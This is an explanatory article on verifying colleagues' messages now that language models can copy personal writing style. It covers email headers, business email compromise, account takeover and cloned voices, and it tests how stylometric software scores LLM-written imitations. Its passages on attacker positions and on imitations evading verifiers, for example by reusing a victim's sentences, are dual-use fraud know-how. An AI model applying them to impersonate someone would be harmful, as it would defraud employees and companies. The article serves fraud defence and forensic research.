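# Authenticating colleagues when language models can imitate personal writing style

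## What a message from a colleague does and does not prove

Authentication means establishing that a message or request comes from the person it claims to come from. In an office, passwords and mail server checks do part of this work. People do the rest, since they know how their colleagues write and tend to trust a message that sounds right. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, have made that habit less reliable because they can now write like a particular person from a few samples. Style imitation means producing text meant to pass as the writing of a particular real person. How much a familiar style still proves depends on what it was evidence of before, as the example of a routine payment request shows.

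Suppose an employee in a company's finance department receives this message under the director's name: "Morning - can you swap the bank details for the packaging people before Thursday's run? New ones attached. Ta, J." The director always writes this way, with one word of greeting, a dash where other people put a comma, and "ta" for thanks. The supplier is real, the company owes it money, and payments go out on Thursdays. If the message is a fraud and the employee makes the change, this week's payment goes to a thief.

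### Four questions about one message

The employee needs to know whether the director wants the supplier's money to go to the new bank account. The message is only indirect evidence of this, through three other facts: which account sent it, who controlled that account at the time, and who composed the words. Usually the account belongs to the director, who also controlled it and wrote the message, so nobody bothers to consider these facts separately. But someone else can be involved in any of them, often for an innocent reason.

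Many mail programs display the sender's name prominently and make the address less visible, and anyone can set up an account under any name. The address is also harder to interpret than it seems. *Internet Message Format* (Resnick, 2008), the standard for how an email is laid out, specifies that the "From" line should not contain any mailbox that doesn't belong to the message's author, but the format alone can't make software follow this rule. The standard also provides a separate "Sender" line. Its example, which also appears in Microsoft's *What do we mean when we refer to the 'sender'*, is a secretary who sends a message for someone else. The secretary's mailbox goes under "Sender" and the author's under "From".

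The designers of email distinguished the person who sends a message from the person who writes it, but the distinction has since blurred. Mail systems began to check the "From" line strictly, and mailing lists started putting their own addresses there because the messages they forwarded kept failing the checks. Crocker (2021), in *Email Author Header Field*, concluded that the line now mainly identifies whoever handled the message, and proposed an extra "Author" line to preserve the original name. Even in honest mail, then, the "From" line largely records who passed the message on, though most readers take it to name the writer.

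The director's real address on a message is good evidence that the message came from the director's account, but it doesn't prove who sent it. An assistant may have permission to send from that mailbox, or a thief may have the password.

Style helps answer only one of the four questions, which is who composed the message. Software can measure style, for instance by counting small words and punctuation marks, and people judge it by feel, but both methods examine only the text. A dash and a "ta" are some reason to think that the director chose these words, but they are no evidence of which account the words came from or who was logged in.

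Knowing who wrote a message also doesn't prove that the person intends the request. An attacker with access to old mail could find a request that the director wrote last March about another bank change and resend it word for word with a new attachment. The style would match perfectly because the director did write it. A genuine request can also fail a style comparison, for example when the director asks an assistant to deal with the packaging people and the assistant writes the message in a quite different style.

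The director may also have been deceived by a letter forged in the supplier's name and passed on the new details in good faith. In that case the account is genuine, the director controls it, wrote the message and does want the change, but the money still goes to a thief. Authenticating the director cannot catch this fraud, so somebody has to check the new details with the supplier.

### Why people go by style anyway

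Employees rely on style partly because they can recognise the director's manner while reading the message, whereas every other check means stopping work, looking something up, or asking the boss a slightly insulting question. Relying on style also used to be reasonable. To imitate a particular director, a fraudster had to get hold of that person's messages, study them and write with care, and somebody mailing thousands of strangers had little reason to go to the trouble.

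People can imitate writing style without a machine, and Microsoft's guide to email fraud lists such mimicry among the methods of criminals who pose as a chief executive. Official advice still relies partly on recognizing how someone speaks. In *Senior U.S. Officials Continue to be Impersonated in Malicious Messaging Campaign* (2025), the FBI told the public to listen closely to tone and word choice when a call or voice message seems to come from someone they know, but acknowledged that a cloned voice can sound nearly identical to the real one. The better advice in that notice is to find a phone number for the person independently and call it.

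### Phishing, and the models that can write it

Phishing means sending messages meant to trick the recipient into an action, such as opening a link, typing in a password or paying a bill. *SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of phishing written by language models, breaks such a message into four parts: a pretext (an invented situation or identity), an inducement that names the action, cues that press the reader to comply, and something to act with, typically a link. In the bank-details message, the pretext is the director's name and the supplier's supposed new account, the inducement is the request to swap the details, the cue is the Thursday deadline, and the thing to act with is the attachment. The scheme has no separate category for writing style, which supports the claimed identity and so belongs to the pretext.

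Generic phishing sends the same message to many people, while spear phishing tailors a deceptive message to its recipient, for example by using the right job title or naming a real supplier. This differs from style imitation, which copies how the supposed sender writes. An attacker can know a finance employee's schedule in detail and still not sound like any particular colleague. *It's Time to Act on the Risk of Efficient Personalized Text Generation* (Iofinova, Jovanovic and Alistarh, 2025) argues that language models let an attacker combine the two cheaply, by picking a sender from among the target's acquaintances, copying that person's style and working in facts about the target.

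In lateral phishing, an attacker sends deceptive messages from a colleague's hijacked account. *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale* (Ho, Cidon and colleagues, 2019) points out that the attacker benefits because recipients trust a name they know and mail filters already classify the account as safe.

Business email compromise is fraud in which someone posing as an executive, colleague or supplier asks for money or data. The bank-details request, if it is false, is an example. The FBI noted in *Business Email Compromise Contributes To Large Scale Business Losses Nationwide* that the criminal typically uses the impersonated person's authority to make the employee act quickly or secretly, which also makes the employee less likely to check. The term is slightly misleading, since the fraud may not involve a compromised mailbox or even email. The definition in the FBI's *2025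 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), which covers complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center, also includes phone numbers and virtual meeting applications.

A language model produces text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. Its developers build it by adjusting a very large number of internal values, called parameters, to fit an enormous body of writing. The user steers it with a prompt, meaning the instructions and any other text the user types or pastes in.

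An attacker can make such a model write like the director in two main ways. The first is prompting with samples, which means pasting some of the director's messages into the prompt and asking for a new one in the same style. This doesn't change the model, and it works with ordinary online chatbots. The second is fine-tuning, which means training the model further on the director's messages, changing its parameters. Fine-tuning is somewhat more demanding, but Iofinova and colleagues estimate that it takes only a few hours on a graphics card that retails for about $1,200, using a model that anyone can download.

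Both methods need some of the director's writing. Where the attacker is writing from mostly determines how much of it they can get and how closely it resembles the messages the employee is used to.

### Four positions an attacker can write from

A lookalike sender writes from outside the company under a similar name or domain, such as a free webmail account with the director's name on it or a web domain one letter off the company's own. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise Tactics Used to Facilitate the Acquisition of Commodities* described criminals who used spoofed company domains together with the names of current or former staff. This attacker receives any reply, so if an employee writes back to ask "is this you?", the attacker will answer yes. But the attacker doesn't have the real account, and an employee who reads the full address carefully can see that, however well the message is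 written.

A lookalike sender also usually has little of the colleague's writing to copy. Some may be public, in interviews or social media posts, but other people have often edited it. Iofinova and colleagues observe that the published work of journalists and scientists is typically edited and collaborative. A director's column in a trade magazine is likewise a poor guide to how the director asks for a quick favour. Iofinova and colleagues nevertheless think that small amounts of public text can be enough. Attackers may also have stolen text to work from, because gangs that break into organisations sometimes publish staff correspondence, and an attacker may have captured somebody else's mailbox. TrendAI's *How AiTM Phishing Bypassed MFA to Hijack a Microsoft 365 Mailbox* describes a well-informed lookalike sender, who controlled a finance employee's mailbox full of supplier correspondence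 and posed as a senior colleague from a lookalike domain.

An unmanaged channel is a personal messaging app or phone number where the organisation doesn't control identities. The director's request arrives on WhatsApp from a number the employee hasn't seen before, with the director's photograph beside it. In the campaign behind the FBI notice, the impostors usually began with a text message, briefly discussed a subject the target knew well, and almost immediately proposed moving to an encrypted app such as Signal. On these apps, the company has no directory for verifying the sender's name and no filter for screening the message.

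An attacker on an unmanaged channel has no company account and no access to the director's private messages unless those were stolen elsewhere. But an employee who knows the director only from email has never seen how the director texts, so they have little to compare the message with, and a brisk, informal note will seem about right whoever wrote it. The attacker can also use the channel to gain further access. The FBI had warned earlier in 2025 that the impostors were building rapport to get into their targets' personal accounts.

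In an account takeover, an attacker controls the colleague's real account and can send messages from it. Everything that would expose a lookalike sender is now correct, including the address and the earlier conversation below the message. The attacker also has the colleague's sent mail, quite possibly years of it, including messages to the same employee about the same supplier. This is the best material for prompting or fine-tuning a model to imitate the colleague. It also shows who approves payments, which invoices are open, and when the next payment run is. According to Microsoft, such attackers may watch the mail for weeks and strike when a large payment is due.

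Intruders can also answer recipients' doubts. Microsoft found that the intruder in an attack on several energy companies picked recipients from recent threads in the captured mailbox, answered those who questioned the message, and deleted the exchange so that the account's owner would not notice. Replying to the director's real address therefore does not show whether the director's account has been compromised.

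When an attacker has taken over a colleague's account, style is almost the only thing in the message itself that could reveal them, and this attacker is the best equipped to imitate it. Often there is hardly any style to imitate. The example that Ho and colleagues print contains only the words "New Contract", a link to view a document, and the sender's usual signature, which is too little for anyone to judge whether it sounds like Alice.

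An attacker who takes over the director's account still lacks the director's voice and face, and cannot stop the employee from checking with the director in person. The fourth position, account takeover combined with imitated live voice or video, removes part of that weakness. The message comes from the real account and suggests a quick call, on which somebody sounds, and perhaps looks, like the director. The attacker needs recordings as well as correspondence, but recordings of a senior executive may be easy to find in public talks and interviews. The FBI's description of business email compromise includes both text generators for emails that mimic a chief executive and cloned voices for requesting the payment. A language model can also use the emails in the mailbox to script the call, so that, as Iofinova and colleagues warn, the cloned voice uses the person's habitual wording.

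Even this attacker needs the employee to use a channel the attacker chose. If the employee ignores the meeting link and calls the number the company has had on file for years, the director's own phone rings, unless the attacker has also tricked the phone company into moving that number to another handset, a fraud called SIM swapping. The attacker also doesn't know what the director has never put in writing, such as what the two talked about over lunch.

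## How software compares writing styles, and how often it errs

The finance employee who reads "Ta, J." and thinks of the director is comparing the message with earlier ones from memory. Software can make a similar comparison with numbers, which is called stylometry. It often counts punctuation, short character sequences and function words (small grammatical words such as "the", "of" and "before"). Authorship verification means deciding whether the author of a set of known texts also wrote a questioned text. Forensic linguists use it on threatening letters, and historians have tried it on writings attributed to Julius Caesar. In the bank-details case, the known texts would be the director's old emails and the questioned text would be the new request.

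### From old emails to a score

Emails are full of quoted replies and standard signatures, so the first step is to delete these. Much of the research uses emails from the energy company Enron, made public during the investigation of its collapse. Nini, Halvani and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar as a behavioral biometric*, removed greetings, closing formulas and signatures from these emails before comparing them. The same cleaning would remove "Morning" and "Ta, J." from the director's message, so the software would not process the parts a colleague recognises most easily.

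The next step is to mask the topic. Two emails about packaging invoices share many words even if different people wrote them, so counting those words measures the subject more than the author. A program called POSNoise keeps function words and punctuation but replaces topic words with labels such as N for noun, V for verb and P for name. The director's request would become something like "can you V the N N for the N N before P's N?" Nini and colleagues argue that the grammatical patterns that remain are a good place to look for an individual's style. People produce these patterns from habit, much as they walk or form letters by hand, and probably don't know which ones are peculiar to them.

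The program then breaks the texts into features it can count or compare and scores how well the questioned text matches the known ones. The methods differ mainly in how they compute this score.

### Four ways to compute the score

N-gram tracing is the simplest method. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive items. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (Zeng and Nini, 2026) used runs of nine characters, such as "can you s" in unmasked text. The program makes one list of the different runs in the questioned text and another of those in the known texts, then divides the number of runs that appear in both by the length of the shorter list. A score near 1 means that almost every run in the new message also appears in the director's mail. But ten years of anyone's mail will contain most ordinary runs of English, so the score means little until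 the program has also scored other people's messages.

The impostors method, which Koppel and Winter published in 2014, makes that comparison part of the score. The program collects texts by other people, called impostors, and ranks these texts and the director's known text by similarity to the questioned message. It repeats the ranking many times, using a random selection of features each time. Zeng and Nini used a version with 100 impostor texts and 25 rounds. If the director wrote the message, the director's text should keep ranking near the top whichever features the program uses.

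The impostor texts have to be in the same genre as the director's. Nini and colleagues cite a test by Halvani in which the method judged 92% of chat logs correctly when the impostor texts were also chat logs. When they were business emails or academic articles, it judged 54% correctly, barely better than chance.

LambdaG, which Nini and colleagues introduced, compares grammars. From the director's masked emails the program builds a grammar model, which gives the probability of each token (a function word, a label or a punctuation mark) after the tokens that precede it in the sentence. It also builds a set of reference models, 100 in the original tests, each from a random sample of other people's sentences as large as the director's own sample. For every token in the questioned message, it then computes:

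λ(token) = average over all reference models of log [ P(token, given the preceding tokens, in the director's model) ÷ P(token, given the preceding tokens, in the reference model) ]

The message's score is the sum of its tokens' contributions. If "for" follows "the N N" with a probability of 0.12 in the director's model and 0.04 in the reference models, it is three times as probable in the director's model and raises the score. A sequence that everybody uses, such as "of the", has nearly the same probability in every model and adds almost nothing. Because the score is a sum, an analyst can colour each word by its contribution to see which words produced the result.

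LUAR, short for Learning Universal Authorship Representations, is a neural network that converts a text into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers. Its developers trained it on Reddit comments by about a million users to produce similar lists for texts by the same person and dissimilar lists for texts by different people. To compare two texts, the program computes the cosine distance between their lists, which is close to 0 when the lists point in nearly the same direction and grows as they diverge. An analyst can't easily trace a LUAR distance back to particular words.

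### Turning a score into evidence

The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence supports the director's authorship, which a raw score does not. It is the probability of the evidence if the director wrote the message, divided by its probability if someone else did. A ratio of 10 means the evidence is ten times more probable if the director wrote the message, a ratio of 1 is no evidence either way, and a ratio of one tenth means the evidence is ten times more probable if someone else wrote it. Multiplying the prior odds that the director wrote the message, meaning the odds before the comparison, by the likelihood ratio gives the updated odds.

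LambdaG's raw score looks like the logarithm of such a ratio, but it is usually far too extreme. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, point out that a logarithm of 4 means 10,000 to 1, while many raw scores fall between 50 and 100. They suspect this happens because the sum counts every token as new evidence, even when a writer repeats a construction. Someone who has used a favourite construction once is likely to use it again, so the second use adds little evidence.

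Calibration corrects this. Barlow and colleagues compare it to weather forecasting, where a forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. In authorship work, the analyst runs the method on pairs of texts whose authors are known and fits a line, calibrated score = α + β × raw score, to make the scores match how often they turn out to be right. The pairs have to resemble the case at hand, so checking payment requests requires short, businesslike messages by many people, which few companies will have ready. Barlow and colleagues had only 40 calibration pairs for one set of workplace emails, and some of the calibrated results were worse than no evidence. They propose a shortcut that needs no such pairs, multiplying the raw score by the share of words that occur only once in the questioned text. It did at least as well as ordinary calibration in about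 45% of their tests.

In the last step, a mail filter flags any message that falls beyond a set threshold. Any threshold produces two kinds of error. In a false acceptance, the check attributes an impostor's text to the claimed author, and in a false alarm, it attributes a genuine text to somebody else. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other.

### One benchmark, worked through

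In *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, Gupta and Ishihara (2026) tried six embedding models on human writing to find a reliable measure of style before testing imitations. They took Amazon product reviews of about 700 words by 2,144 people and formed 2,144 pairs of reviews by the same person and 2,144 pairs by different people. They repeated this ten times with new random pairs. No reviewer had two reviews in the same product category, so a same-author pair could not match simply because both reviews were about headphones, for example.

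A version of LUAR did best. The average distance was 0.197 between two reviews by the same person and 0.371 between two reviews by different people, and a threshold of 0.265 best separated the two kinds of pair. The AUC was 0.96, compared with 0.5 for guessing, which means that a random same-author pair has a smaller distance than a random different-author pair 96% of the time.

Gupta and Ishihara also report a Cohen's d of 2.46, which is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread of the distances around them. If both sets of distances follow bell curves with equal spread, a threshold halfway between the averages, at 0.284, lies 1.23 spreads from each. About 11% of each curve lies beyond that threshold, so the check would wrongly flag about 11% of genuine texts and accept about 11% of other people's.

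The assumption is reasonable overall, since two such curves would give the measured AUC of 0.96, but it fits less well in detail. At Gupta and Ishihara's threshold of 0.265, it implies 17% false alarms and 7% false acceptances. Their best threshold is below the halfway point, which suggests that the same-author distances cluster more tightly than the different-author distances. In that case, 17% is probably too high.

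Under the same assumption, the likelihood ratio depends on the distance. A text at the average same-author distance of 0.197 is about 21 times more probable if the claimed author wrote it than if someone else did. At the cutoff of 0.265, the ratio is only about 2, yet the check still accepts texts just below it.

### When almost every message is genuine

An error rate of 11% is too high even for a check that only issues warnings, because nearly all messages are genuine and the check would wrongly flag 11% of them. Suppose a company's staff receive 10,000 internal messages a day, one of them from an impostor. Each day the check would raise about 1,100 false alarms and catch, on average, 0.9 impostors. Spending two minutes on each flag would take about 37 working hours a day, and most people would stop reading the flags after the first week.

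A company could check only payment requests, which are more likely to be false than messages in general. If one request in 100 is false, a flag raises the probability of fraud from 1% to about 8%, because false requests are flagged about eight times as often as genuine ones (89% against 11%). That is enough to justify phoning the director but not accusing anybody, since roughly twelve of every thirteen flagged requests are genuine.

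By the same arithmetic, only about one in 800 requests that pass the check is false. That figure holds only for impostors who write in their own style. The different-author pairs came from people who were reviewing products and weren't trying to sound like anyone else, whereas a fraudster who copies the director's style is trying to reduce the distance that the check measures.

The company could also choose a threshold that raises fewer false alarms but misses more impostors. If the threshold flagged only 1% of genuine messages, the normal curves imply that the check would still catch about 55% of impostors. There would still be 100 false alarms a day in the first example. Among payment requests, 36% of those flagged would be fraudulent, which makes a flag much more useful, but nearly half of the fraudulent requests would pass. These figures also depend on the far ends of the curves, where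 real data are most likely to differ from a normal distribution.

### Short messages

All of these rates come from texts of about 700 words, while the director's request has 19. *How Well Do LLMs Imitate Human Writing Style?* (Jemama and Kumar, 2025) tested a check that combines character sequences with an embedding on student essays of different lengths. The check was right 90.4% of the time above 1,000 words, 89.9% between 200 and 1,000, 81.5% between 50 and 200, and 70.5% below 50. If, below 50 words, it wrongly flags genuine messages at the same rate as it misses fraudulent ones, a flag on a payment request raises the probability of fraud from 1% to only about 2.4%.

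Even 70.5% may be too high, because each same-author pair was the opening and the end of a single essay. The two halves therefore shared a subject, and Jemama and Kumar did not mask topic words.

Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2026) report results in *AuthBench* that appear to contradict this, but many of their different-author pairs require no knowledge of style to tell apart. They tested 47 neural models on texts in ten languages and drew these pairs from the whole collection, so many set, say, a Korean news item against a Spanish poem. The lowest equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where false alarms and false acceptances are equally common) was 10.4% for texts of at most ten tokens (words or pieces of words), 7.8% for 11 to 100 tokens, 6.0% for 101 to 500 and 4.8% for longer texts.

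Another of their tests shows the difficulty better. The models had to search about 22,000 candidates for another text by the same author. The best model included such a text in its top five guesses 19% of the time for texts of at most ten tokens, and 54% of the time for texts above 500 tokens.

The amount of known text also matters. Barlow and colleagues tested LambdaG on text messages, using 100 to 500 tokens each of known and questioned text. They scored the results on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 means the method gives no information. With 100 tokens of known text, scores stayed above 0.9 under every calibration they used. Results became useful when both texts had at least about 200 tokens. On workplace emails from a defunct technology company, some scores were below 0.005, which is practically perfect, once the known text reached several thousand tokens and the questioned text was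 also long.

A director with years of sent mail can easily supply enough known writing. Collecting enough questioned writing is harder, because several thousand tokens amount to dozens of ordinary emails. Stylometry is therefore better suited to deciding whether the same person has been writing from an account all month than to judging one request about a supplier.

### New topics and other kinds of writing

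The effect of text type is clearest in tests by Nini and colleagues, who ran LambdaG and seven other methods on twelve collections. Half of the cases in each collection were same-author pairs, so guessing would score 50%. The table gives the accuracy for seven of the collections.

| Type of text | Average length of questioned text (tokens) | LambdaG | LUAR, topic words left in |
|---|---|---|---|
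| Chat logs | 754 | 95.5% | 95.2% |
| Amazon reviews | 868 | 92.1% | 87.6% |
| Enron emails | 882 | 90.6% | 71.9% |
| Forum posts, changing topic | 2,114 | 87.3% | 61.4% |
| Academic papers | 2,492 | 78.2% | 70.4% |
| Hotel and restaurant reviews | 167 | 76.5% | 74.6% |
| News articles | 942 | 70.5% | 81.2% |

Academic papers were the longest texts and among the hardest for the software, probably because formal prose leaves less room for personal habit and because the two papers by each author were on average more than 15 years apart. Editors had reworked many of the news articles. The informal chat logs were the easiest. A style check would thus have more personal habits to compare at a company whose staff write to each other informally than at one where they write polished memos.

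The email result warrants caution because there were only 96 test cases and each questioned text was several emails joined together. LambdaG wrongly flagged 6 of the 48 genuine texts and accepted 3 of the 48 written by other people.

The forum posts tested how a change of topic affects the results. In a same-author pair, one post came from a site about statistics and the other from a site about academic life, while both posts in a different-author pair came from the statistics site. A method that measures topic will therefore tend to give the wrong answer. With the topic words left in, LUAR fell to 61.4%. The office equivalent is a director who normally writes about sales but this time asks about a bank account.

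PAN, a long-running series of competitions in text forensics, has included such changes in its tests. One entry to the 2015 round, described in *Authorship Verification* (2016), reached an AUC of 0.76 in Dutch but only 0.60 in English, where pairs that crossed topics and genres seemed more common. The 2020 and 2021 rounds used fan fiction from different fictional worlds. *STEB* (2026), a newer collection of tests for style measures, includes the data from those rounds as large-scale cross-domain benchmarks.

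The 2022 round is closer to the problem of authenticating colleagues because it compared different kinds of discourse by the same person. Nini and colleagues report that every entry did worse than a simple baseline that compares counts of character sequences. They also tested AdHominem, the neural network that won in 2020, on the Enron emails. It was right at most 58% of the time, even after further training on emails, so a good result on one kind of writing is little evidence of accuracy on another.

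Software therefore has the same trouble as the finance employee when a request arrives on WhatsApp and only the director's emails are on file. A genuine WhatsApp message may look like someone else's writing, and so may a message that the director dictated or drafted with a chatbot.

### People who imitate on purpose

Forensic linguists encountered deliberate imitation long before language models existed. In the murders of Danielle Jones in 2001 and Jenny Nicholl in 2005, the killers sent text messages from the victims' phones to mislead the investigation. Jamie Starbuck killed his wife Debbie during a trip around the world, then posed as her in emails to her family and friends for almost three years. He had noticed that she used many semicolons, so he used them too. Zeng and Nini report that linguists still told his emails from hers because the two used semicolons for different grammatical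 purposes. He also used more semicolons than she had in her own emails.

The relatives who believed those emails knew Debbie Starbuck well. Only specialists detected the imitation, and they had a lot of text and a reason to be suspicious.

Software may be easier to deceive when an impostor overuses a mannerism that the victim really had. Barlow and colleagues use the Starbuck case to illustrate this weakness in LambdaG, whose raw score rises each time such a mannerism is repeated. An impostor could in principle raise the score more than the real author would. Barlow and colleagues correct for repetition partly to reduce this effect.

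In *Adversarial Stylometry* (2012), Brennan, Afroz and Greenstadt asked volunteers to write a passage in the style of the novelist Cormac McCarthy, then ran the results through several authorship methods of the time. Up to 67% of the imitations succeeded, depending on the method, although the volunteers were not professional writers, did not know stylometry and spent little time on the task. McCarthy's bare sentences and missing punctuation make him unusually easy to imitate, and the methods had to choose among candidate authors instead of accepting or rejecting one. Still, the experiment undermined the idea that amateurs cannot imitate small grammatical habits. Newer methods did better against GPT-4o's imitations in Zeng and Nini's tests.

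### Style checks in email security

The idea of using stylometry against fraudulent email is at least fifteen years old. Nini and colleagues cite work from 2010 that adapted a speaker-recognition system to malicious emails, a 2024 study on detecting phishing, and two studies on detecting hijacked Twitter accounts.

Security researchers soon combined style with other habits. To detect account takeover, Stringhini and Thonnard (2015), in *That Ain't You*, proposed a profile of how each sender writes, when they send mail and whom they write to. The system compared each outgoing message with the profile and, if it didn't match, asked the account's owner to confirm their identity before the message was sent. A false alarm therefore delays an innocent sender by a few seconds and doesn't disturb the recipient.

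In 2018 the security company Trend Micro announced a commercial product, Writing Style DNA, which built a model of an executive's style from past emails and compared it with messages already suspected of impersonating that executive. Checking only suspicious messages eases the base-rate problem. If other signs already put the probability of fraud at one in five, a flag from a check with an 11% error rate raises it to about two in three. Independent measurements of such products on live mail are scarce, though, and a vendor's count of blocked messages doesn't show how many the style comparison alone would have caught.

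Writing style did not become the main defence. In 2019, Ho and colleagues built a detector for lateral phishing that relied on unusual combinations of recipients, typical bait wording and links to rarely visited sites. It did not model how each sender writes. Those signals work even when a message is too short for its style to be measured.

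## Laboratory tests of language models imitating a writer against verification software

The error rates in the previous section apply to impostors who write in their own style. A fraudster can instead give a language model some of the director's emails and ask for another one like them. Several research teams have produced imitations this way and run them through verification software. The share that the software accepted ranged from none to about 96% across experiments. Much of that variation comes from how the teams set up their tests.

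### GPT-4o against six verifiers

Zeng and Nini simulated an attacker with no special skill who has samples of the victim's writing and an ordinary commercial model, OpenAI's GPT-4o. The samples came from 76 writers of Enron emails, 46 writers of text messages and online chats, and 60 Twitter users.

In each collection, the researchers chose one text by somebody who wasn't a target and asked GPT-4o to rewrite it in each target's style. Since the content stays the same, differences between the scores come from the imitation, not the subject. But the result for each collection depends on a single starting text. For the tweets and text messages, that text was several unrelated messages joined together.

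The researchers tried four ways of prompting GPT-4o to imitate a writer. The first was a one-sentence request. The second had GPT-4o write its own instructions first. The third gave it the role of a specialist in mimicry and a checklist that included punctuation, rare words and typing errors. The fourth had it draft three plans, vote for the best, write five versions and vote again. The fourth method helped very little, and no prompt did consistently better than the one-sentence request.

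The verifiers were n-gram tracing, the impostors method, LambdaG and three neural networks: LUAR, AdHominem and STAR, which was trained on social media posts. Zeng and Nini converted every score into a calibrated likelihood ratio, and most favoured an author other than the person being imitated. STAR gave the strongest evidence against the imitations in all three collections. AdHominem did worst, with ratios close to 1, the value that favours neither side.

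The verifiers were most confident about tweets and least confident about emails, the collection most similar to the director's bank-details request. The evidence still favoured rejecting the emails, but less strongly.

Zeng and Nini chart average likelihood ratios but do not report the overall share of imitations that were accepted. They compare how often each verifier rejected imitations with how often it rejected genuine texts by other people. LambdaG and the impostors method rejected imitations slightly less often, so imitating the writer gave GPT-4o some advantage against them. LUAR and STAR rejected imitations more often. On emails, LUAR's rejection rate was 69% higher in relative terms for imitations than for other people's texts, and the rate for n-gram tracing was 40% higher.

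The 69% is less impressive than it sounds. No verifier can reject more than 100% of texts, so LUAR can have rejected at most 59% of other people's genuine emails to begin with, which means it accepted at least 41% of emails from people who weren't trying to sound like the target.

### Too many different words

Surprisingly, verification software rejects a language model's imitation of the victim more easily than a stranger's ordinary writing. Zeng and Nini propose that this is because people repeat themselves more than GPT-4o does.

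All texts were cut to the same length and compared on three measures of variety. The type-token ratio is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next word is, given how often the writer uses each one. The third measure is the size of the text after compression, since repetitive text shrinks more. GPT-4o's imitations scored higher than the target's own writing on all three measures, in every collection.

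A person who has ended forty emails with "let me know if that works" will probably do so again, but a model imitating them tends to reword the phrase. N-gram tracing gives a lower score to a text that lacks the writer's stock phrases.

This may not be the full explanation. Zeng and Nini masked the topic words before running n-gram tracing, so labels would have replaced most of the varied nouns and verbs. For variety to explain the result, it would have to extend to small words and sentence patterns as well. Zeng and Nini also left GPT-4o's randomness settings at their defaults and did not test whether more repetitive output would pass more often.

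The researchers suspect that LUAR and STAR, networks whose workings are hard to inspect, partly detect machine-written text in general. A model's email differs from the director's in personal habits, as a stranger's does, but it also differs from human writing.

*PersonalBench* (2026) supports this suspicion. It used Qwen 3, a model anyone can download, to imitate 50 bloggers, and scored the output with LUAR, where a higher score means more similar writing. Posts by the same blogger averaged 0.756 and posts by different bloggers 0.626. The imitations scored between 0.484 and 0.508. If they had merely failed to capture the blogger's style, they should have scored about 0.63, like another person's posts, so something besides the missing personal style lowered their scores. The writing samples did have some effect, because the imitations were a little closer to the intended blogger (0.497) than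 to the others (0.459).

Gupta and Ishihara found such general signatures with a much simpler tool. They trained a classifier on word counts to tell apart product reviews by humans and by six language models. It classified about 87% of all the reviews correctly, and more than 95% of the human ones. Contractions such as "I've" and "don't" ranked among the most useful words. Several appear twice in the ranking, most likely because the software treated straight and curly apostrophes as different characters. If so, part of the signature comes from typography rather than writing style.

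A verifier that works partly by detecting AI-generated text is useful against a fraudster who pastes in raw chatbot output, but it loses that advantage when the text no longer shows signs of machine generation.

Short messages contain little vocabulary to measure. The director's request has 19 words, 18 of them different, so its type-token ratio is 0.95. Almost any message of that length would score about the same, no matter which person or model wrote it.

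### Six newer models and a hundred reviewers

In December 2025 and January 2026, Gupta and Ishihara tested six models newer than GPT-4o (2024) on Amazon reviews, using the version of LUAR and the distance threshold of 0.265 described in the previous section. They chose 100 reviewers with six reviews each and split each person's reviews into two groups of three. A model received one group, about 2,100 words, and had to write a 600- to 900-word review of a kind of product the samples did not cover.

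The researchers used a simple prompt to learn the style and write a new review, and a detailed prompt that listed features to imitate and forbade copying. Two groups and two prompts gave four texts per reviewer, or 2,400 across the six models. The table shows how many imitations came within the threshold and how many sentences exactly matched one in the samples.

| Model | Accepted, simple prompt | Accepted, detailed prompt | Identical sentences, simple / detailed |
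|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 29% | 36% | 743 / 690 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2% | 3% | 11 / 17 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3% | 0% | 38 / 2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 0% | 2 / 3 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 0% | 0% | 13 / 1 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 0% | 0% | 34 / 47 |

Across both prompts, Gemini passed in 32.5% of cases, Claude in 2.5% and Grok in 1.5%. By the estimate in the previous section, the same threshold would accept roughly 7% of reviews by other people writing as themselves, so Claude and Grok passed less often than ordinary strangers would. Two reviews by different people were on average 0.371 apart, while Claude's imitations averaged 0.377 from the samples and those of the four weakest models more than 0.43. Only Gemini's imitations, at 0.300, were closer to the samples than a randomly chosen person's reviews would be, and they were still much farther apart than two reviews by the same person, at 0.197.

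An earlier experiment on the same kind of text also found poor imitation. Thompson and Ishihara (2025), in *Unveiling Identity Deception in Cybercrime*, gave ChatGPT samples by 50 Amazon reviewers and found that it often relied on a limited set of words and expressions. Version 4 did modestly better than version 3.5.

The finding that machine text is too varied is compatible with the repeated use of a limited set of expressions. A model can avoid repetition within one text and still use the same expressions across many texts, whichever writer it is meant to imitate.

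### Does copying count as imitation?

Gemini got its result largely by reusing the samples. It produced around 700 sentences identical to ones it had been shown, or between three and four per review, with either prompt, so the detailed prompt's ban on copying made almost no difference. When Gupta and Ishihara compared the two halves of each person's own reviews, they found only 58 identical sentences across all 100 people. Gemini also reused sentences with small changes. One reviewer had complained about persuading Fitbit to add a feature, and Gemini wrote "Convincing the developers to implement it is the hard part", changing only the name.

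The other five models mostly reused fewer phrases than the human reviewers did, which fits what Zeng and Nini found with GPT-4o. Sounding like a particular person depends partly on repeating phrases about as often as that person does, and none of the six models did this.

Gupta and Ishihara do not regard Gemini's copying as imitation of style, and they recommend that researchers check for reused text before crediting a model with mimicry. They are right if the question is what a model has learned about a writer, but an attacker only needs the message to be accepted, and reusing the director's own sentences is an excellent way to sound like the director. For a company deciding whether to rely on a style check, Gemini's 32.5% is therefore a real failure rate under those conditions.

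The test conditions favoured copying because the score measured the distance between each imitation and the same reviews the model had been shown. A company would compare a suspicious message with the emails it has on file, which may not be the ones the attacker used. A copied sentence would still contain the director's real habits, but it would probably overlap less with the emails on file.

Copying is also less flexible when an email has to make a particular request. A long review has room for sentences that fit almost any product, such as "And THAT is all that matters to me". In a 19-word message, the request takes up nearly all the space, so the attacker needs an old message that asked for nearly the same thing. An intruder in the director's mailbox may well find one, and the attack is then close to resending the old request with a new attachment.

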